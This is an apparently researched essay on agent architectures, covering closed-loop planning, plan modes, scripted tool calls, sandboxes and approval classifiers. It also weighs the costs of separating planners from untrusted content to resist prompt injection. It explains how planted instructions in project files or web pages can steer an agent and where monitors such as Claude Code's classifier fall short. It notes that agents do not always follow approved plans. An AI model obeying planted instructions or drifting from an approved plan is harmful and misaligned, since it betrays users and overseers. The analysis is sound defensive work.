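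Jiang and colleagues would like websites to build and maintain these functions, since their developers know what is about to change. Sites would label the parts of each page that verbs depend on and promise to keep those labels stable. Each site would also publish its verbs under its own name, so Amazon's might include "amazon.com::addToCart". Until then, volunteers and other companies could record themselves completing a task and have software turn the recording into a verb, much as people already write browser extensions for sites they don't own.

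They also have to decide how much each verb should do. If a shop offers a single "buy" verb, the agent can't compare products first, but if every menu needs its own verb, the plan becomes almost as long as a series of clicks. A bigger obstacle may be that many sites earn money from advertisements on their pages, which an agent doesn't see when it calls a function. Jiang and colleagues answer that a verb could still pause for the user to confirm a purchase or view a page, and that sites will invest in verbs once enough customers arrive through agents, much as businesses rebuilt their websites for mobile phones.

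## Which designs developers choose and why

The companies that make the main coding agents mostly never stopped using closed loops, so predictions that developers will return to them don't apply to most of these companies. OpenAI's Codex runs a full closed loop, and according to Bolin the same loop underlies its terminal, cloud and code editor versions. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide for Codex users, lists "Not letting the agent see its work" among the common mistakes. Users make this mistake when they forget to explain how to build and test their project, which leaves the agent unable to check its own changes.

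Snowflake, a data company, sells an agent that writes code and database queries. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the agent's default mode is to start making changes immediately, run tests and keep working until the task is finished.

Anthropic also has separate sets of tools for operating a computer and operating a browser. Developers can let Claude call many other tools from inside a script, but Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* specifies that these two sets accept only direct calls, so the result of a click goes back to the model rather than to a program the model wrote earlier.

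Developers once had more reason to choose agents that plan before they act. In February 2024, LangChain, which makes software for building agents, released three templates for such agents, including versions of ReWOO and of Kim and colleagues' compiler. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024) promised that these agents would be faster and cheaper because they wouldn't call their large model after every action. Even then, only the ReWOO template kept the planner from revising its plan.

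The cost argument for open-loop agents has since weakened. Bolin writes that when a provider can reuse its earlier computation, the cost of running the model grows in proportion to the conversation's length rather than its square. An open-loop agent still makes fewer calls, but on long tasks this saves less than it would without that reuse.

### Plans for a person to approve

Several coding agents now have a "plan mode", which is a closed loop despite its name. In Claude Code's version, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the software normally blocks edits until the user approves. When the plan is ready, the user can let Claude carry it out without routine interruptions, review each edit, or send the plan back for more work.

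Before it proposed anything for the program that crashed on records without a date, Claude could find both the function that reads dates and the file that sorts the records. A planner that couldn't see the results of its actions would have had to guess that the sorting file mattered.

Codex's plan mode also gathers information and asks the user questions first. xAI's coding agent can enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends the mode for unclear requirements and major restructuring, and advises against it for renaming things or fixing obvious bugs. Snowflake's agent can read but not change anything until the user approves its plan.

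Once the user approves a plan in Claude Code, the agent can make edits and its loop resumes, but the software doesn't force it to follow the plan. A training course from Anthropic suggests that teams track how often the finished changes still match the saved plan, a sign that the agent doesn't always follow it.

Plan mode gives a person an early chance to catch a misunderstanding, and it produces a record of what the agent intended. Del Rosario and colleagues consider that kind of record essential in finance and logistics. But plan mode offers little protection from prompt injection, because the agent reads the project's files before it writes the plan. Someone who planted an instruction in one of those files could influence the plan, and the user would have to notice the tampering.

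### Scripts inside the loop

Developers do cut feedback by choice when it saves tokens. With programmatic tool calling, Claude writes a script that makes several tool calls and returns only what the script prints. Anthropic gives the example of checking which of 20 employees have exceeded their budgets. An ordinary agent would look up each employee in turn and read thousands of expense items. With a script, it goes like this:

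1. Claude writes a program that looks up all 20 employees, adds up their expenses and compares the totals with their limits.
2. The program runs in an isolated container. Whenever it needs a tool, it pauses until the result arrives, then continues.
3. The program prints the names of the employees who overspent.
4. Claude reads those few lines and decides what to do next.

The script can contain conditions and loops, so it is a small branching plan. Unlike in CaMeL, the model that wrote the script then sees its output. If the output looks odd, Claude can write another script or look at the expense items directly.

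Anthropic's strongest results come from web search. *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes a version of its search tool that lets Claude write code to filter web pages before reading them. Questions in the BrowseComp benchmark have one obscure fact as the answer, while those in DeepSearchQA require a complete list of answers. DeepSearchQA is scored by F1, which falls if the agent includes wrong answers or misses right ones.

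| Benchmark | Model | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| BrowseComp | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepSearchQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepSearchQA | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

Anthropic reports an average improvement of 11%, which matches the table only if it means percentage points. Input tokens fell by 24%, but the cost fell for Sonnet and rose for Opus. Models also have to write the filtering code, and providers charge more for output than for input.

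Here the planner did better when it saw less, so the penalty was negative. Irrelevant text on web pages probably distracts the model, as it seemed to distract Gemini in Choudhary and colleagues' tests. But the agents without filtering couldn't run code, so some of the gain may come from using code to calculate and cross-check. An agent can also search again if its filter discards the answer. A planner that had to write every search and filter before the first page loaded might do much worse.

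The gains are smaller elsewhere. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, scripts cut the input tokens Anthropic bills for by about 38% without changing accuracy. In customers' real use, savings were typically 20% to 40% when an agent had 10 to 49 tools. On τ²-bench, the customer-service test, scores didn't change and costs rose by about 8%, because the agent made only one or two calls at a time, too few for a script to save anything.

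Other companies have adopted the same approach. OpenAI added its version with the release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, turned on a similar feature by default in its portals for connecting agents to tools, according to its *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026). Much of Cloudflare's saving comes from giving the model one tool for running code instead of a long description of every available tool, which is unrelated to feedback. Carey's *Code Mode* calls the resulting code "a compact plan".

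According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *Introducing Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*, Claude for Excel uses scripts to read and change spreadsheets with thousands of rows. Anthropic also uses this method when measuring its models, and *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026) includes it in the set-up that outsiders need to match the company's published search results.

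Anthropic and OpenAI also give similar advice about when not to use programmatic tool calling. Anthropic considers it a weak fit when Claude has to think about each result before making the next call. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends it for stages with "predictable control flow" and recommends direct calls when each result needs fresh judgment or the work needs approval. These are roughly the cases where an ideal planner would do worse if it couldn't see each result before choosing its next action.

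None of this defends against prompt injection, because whatever the script prints goes straight to the planner, including any planted instruction that survives the filter. Scripts can also add a risk, and Anthropic warns developers to check tool results in case something later runs them as code.

### Approvals, sandboxes and prototypes

For security, the coding products rely mainly on limiting what the agent may do. In one common setting, OpenAI's Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project's folder, but it needs approval to edit anything elsewhere or use the network. Calls that a connected app labels as destructive always need approval. This fits David C's advice to rely on safeguards outside the model, which a developer can follow without changing the planner's feedback.

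Limits of this kind suit coding better than paying invoices. An agent can fix a bug while confined to the project's folder, but an agent that pays invoices must be able to send money, which is the ability an attacker wants.

In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews risky actions so that the user doesn't have to. The classifier receives the user's messages and most of Claude's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so text from a hostile web page can't reach it directly. Claude still reads the results in full, after another system has scanned them for suspicious content.

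Withholding information from the classifier also has a drawback. Suppose Claude runs a command to find an old folder, stores the folder's location under a short name, and then tries to delete whatever that name refers to. The classifier never received the location, so it can't determine what Claude is about to delete, and it blocks the command. Claude has to rewrite the command with the location spelled out. This wastes a step, but it is a much smaller drawback than hiding every result from the planner would be.

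Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. On Enterprise plans it normally starts in manual mode, in which it asks before most edits and commands. Perhaps Anthropic expects large companies to want to choose the mode themselves. Anthropic warns all users that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

Designs that hide untrusted content from the planner to stop prompt injection, such as CaMeL, Fides, Secure-CUA and Baya, are research prototypes, and none of the products above ships with one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparisons make these designs look worse than they are. The paper puts the loss on AgentDojo at up to 30% of task completion. But the unprotected agents in those comparisons could take any action, which real products don't allow. GitHub's Copilot Chat,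 for example, can read freely in the VS Code editor but needs the user's permission for other tool calls.

Kolluri and colleagues therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks. Their measure, TCR@k, is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals each. Earlier studies had in effect compared a protected agent at k = 0 with an unprotected one with no limit on k.

An agent that tracks where its information came from needs approval only when untrusted content might have influenced an action. Adding this tracking to an ordinary agent cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing how many tasks it completed. That agent apparently still read every result, so this reduction in approvals doesn't require separating planning from results.

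The prototype Prudentia builds on Fides, whose planner can open a hidden result, but its later actions may then need the user's approval. Prudentia's planner is told these rules and has to explain why it needs to open a result. It can also ask the user to vouch for the content first. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without any approvals, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

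Vouching for an email works only if the user spots any line that shouldn't be there. Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without attacks and assumed that people would approve the actions, so they measured how often the agent interrupts the user but not how well the user protects it. Even so, their argument changes the baseline for a separated design, which in practice competes with a closed-loop agent that keeps stopping to ask for approval.

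### What separation has to prevent

A rough calculation shows when a company should accept the penalty. Let V be the value of a finished task, d the drop in the success rate, and c the extra running cost per attempt. Let H be the harm from a successful attack and q the chance, per attempt, of an attack that the separated design would have stopped. Separation pays if

qH > dV + c

Choudhary and colleagues' WebArena results give two values of d. If a finished task is worth $10 and we ignore running costs for now, the drop in success rate from 55.12% to 13.17% with branching plans loses 0.4195 × $10, or about $4.20 per attempt. The drop to 53.55% with filtered feedback loses about $0.16. The table gives the value of q at which each design breaks even.

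| Harm from one attack | Branching plan | Filtered feedback |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 attempt in 24 | 1 attempt in 640 |
| $1,000 | 1 attempt in 240 | 1 attempt in 6,400 |
| $10,000 | 1 attempt in 2,400 | 1 attempt in 64,000 |

The thresholds depend only on the ratio of possible harm to the task's value. A $100 task that could do $10,000 of harm has the same thresholds as a $10 task that could do $1,000. So the branching plan makes sense for low-value tasks that could do great harm, such as paying small bills from an account with a large balance. It makes little sense for valuable tasks that can do only limited damage, such as most coding in a sandbox.

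Running costs can easily outweigh filtered feedback's 16 cents. Its 39,000 extra tokens add about 12 cents at an assumed price of $3 per million. An attempt also took 285 seconds longer than with the closed loop. That delay costs $2.38 if someone whose time is worth $30 an hour is waiting for the result, but almost nothing if the agent works overnight.

The 16 cents is also the lowest estimate available. Claude and GPT lost at least 5.7 points on average with the same system, which comes to at least $0.57. SA-CUA's loss of 19 to 42 points on other tasks would cost $1.90 to $4.20, and the higher figure is as much as the branching plan costs.

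The hardest number to estimate is q. Prompt injection tests measure how often an attack works once the agent has met it, but q also depends on how often agents meet attacks, which will vary enormously between a company's internal files and the open web. Suppose one attempt in 100 meets an attack that would cost $1,000 if it succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attack success rates of 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 1.5% for Claude Fable 5. At those rates, the expected loss per attempt is $3.61 with GPT-4.1 and $0.15 with Claude Fable 5.

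If filtered feedback stopped every attack, its benefit would far outweigh its penalty for GPT-4.1 and roughly equal it for Fable 5. The branching plan wouldn't be worthwhile for either model. Better models can therefore weaken the case for separation even if the penalty stays the same. But new attacks could push Fable 5's attack success rate well above 1.5%, and no separated design stops every attack.

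The calculation should also include the cost of human approvals. If a person earning $30 an hour takes 20 seconds to check a payment, each check costs 17 cents, about the same as the cost of tasks lost to filtered feedback. Five checks per task cost 83 cents, and the protection they provide depends on the person's attention. Kolluri and colleagues' argument is strongest here, because a separated design that removes most of these interruptions could save enough labor to cover its cost even if it never prevented a theft.

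The choice of design depends on who is liable when an agent causes a loss. If an agent sends a customer's money to a thief and the customer bears the loss, the company that made the agent suffers mainly in reputation, while every failed task immediately makes its product look worse. The company therefore has less reason than its customer to accept more failed tasks in exchange for security. A bank that has to refund the money would weigh the same trade-off differently, and it may also want a plan it can show an auditor before the agent acts. A closed-loop agent can provide a full log only of what it has already done.

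### Whether there is anything to return from

The forecast of a return to closed loops correctly describes the design of most of these products, but not how they came to use it. Codex, Claude Code and Snowflake's agent all read results as they work, and their plan modes pause for approval but keep the loop. Coding is a poor test of the forecast because feedback is easy to get and a sandbox limits the harm an agent can do. A developer would have little reason to give up feedback even if doing so reduced performance only slightly.

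The prediction is more useful for agents that handle email, purchases and money. On ordinary web pages and desktops, planning everything in advance causes such large losses that few companies would accept them, and a company that tried it would probably reverse the decision. With well-designed typed tools, the losses are often small enough that a bank or a payroll department could reasonably accept them.

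Developers already use scripts to handle some of the work out of the planner's view, because this saves tokens and sometimes improves accuracy. They are also removing some of the human checks that they rely on instead of separating the planner from the results of its actions. In its course, Anthropic expects auto mode to become the default for routine work, with engineers reviewing finished work after longer sessions instead of watching each edit. As people approve fewer actions, a company depends more on the model to ignore planted instructions, and would gain more from a design in which the planner never reads them.
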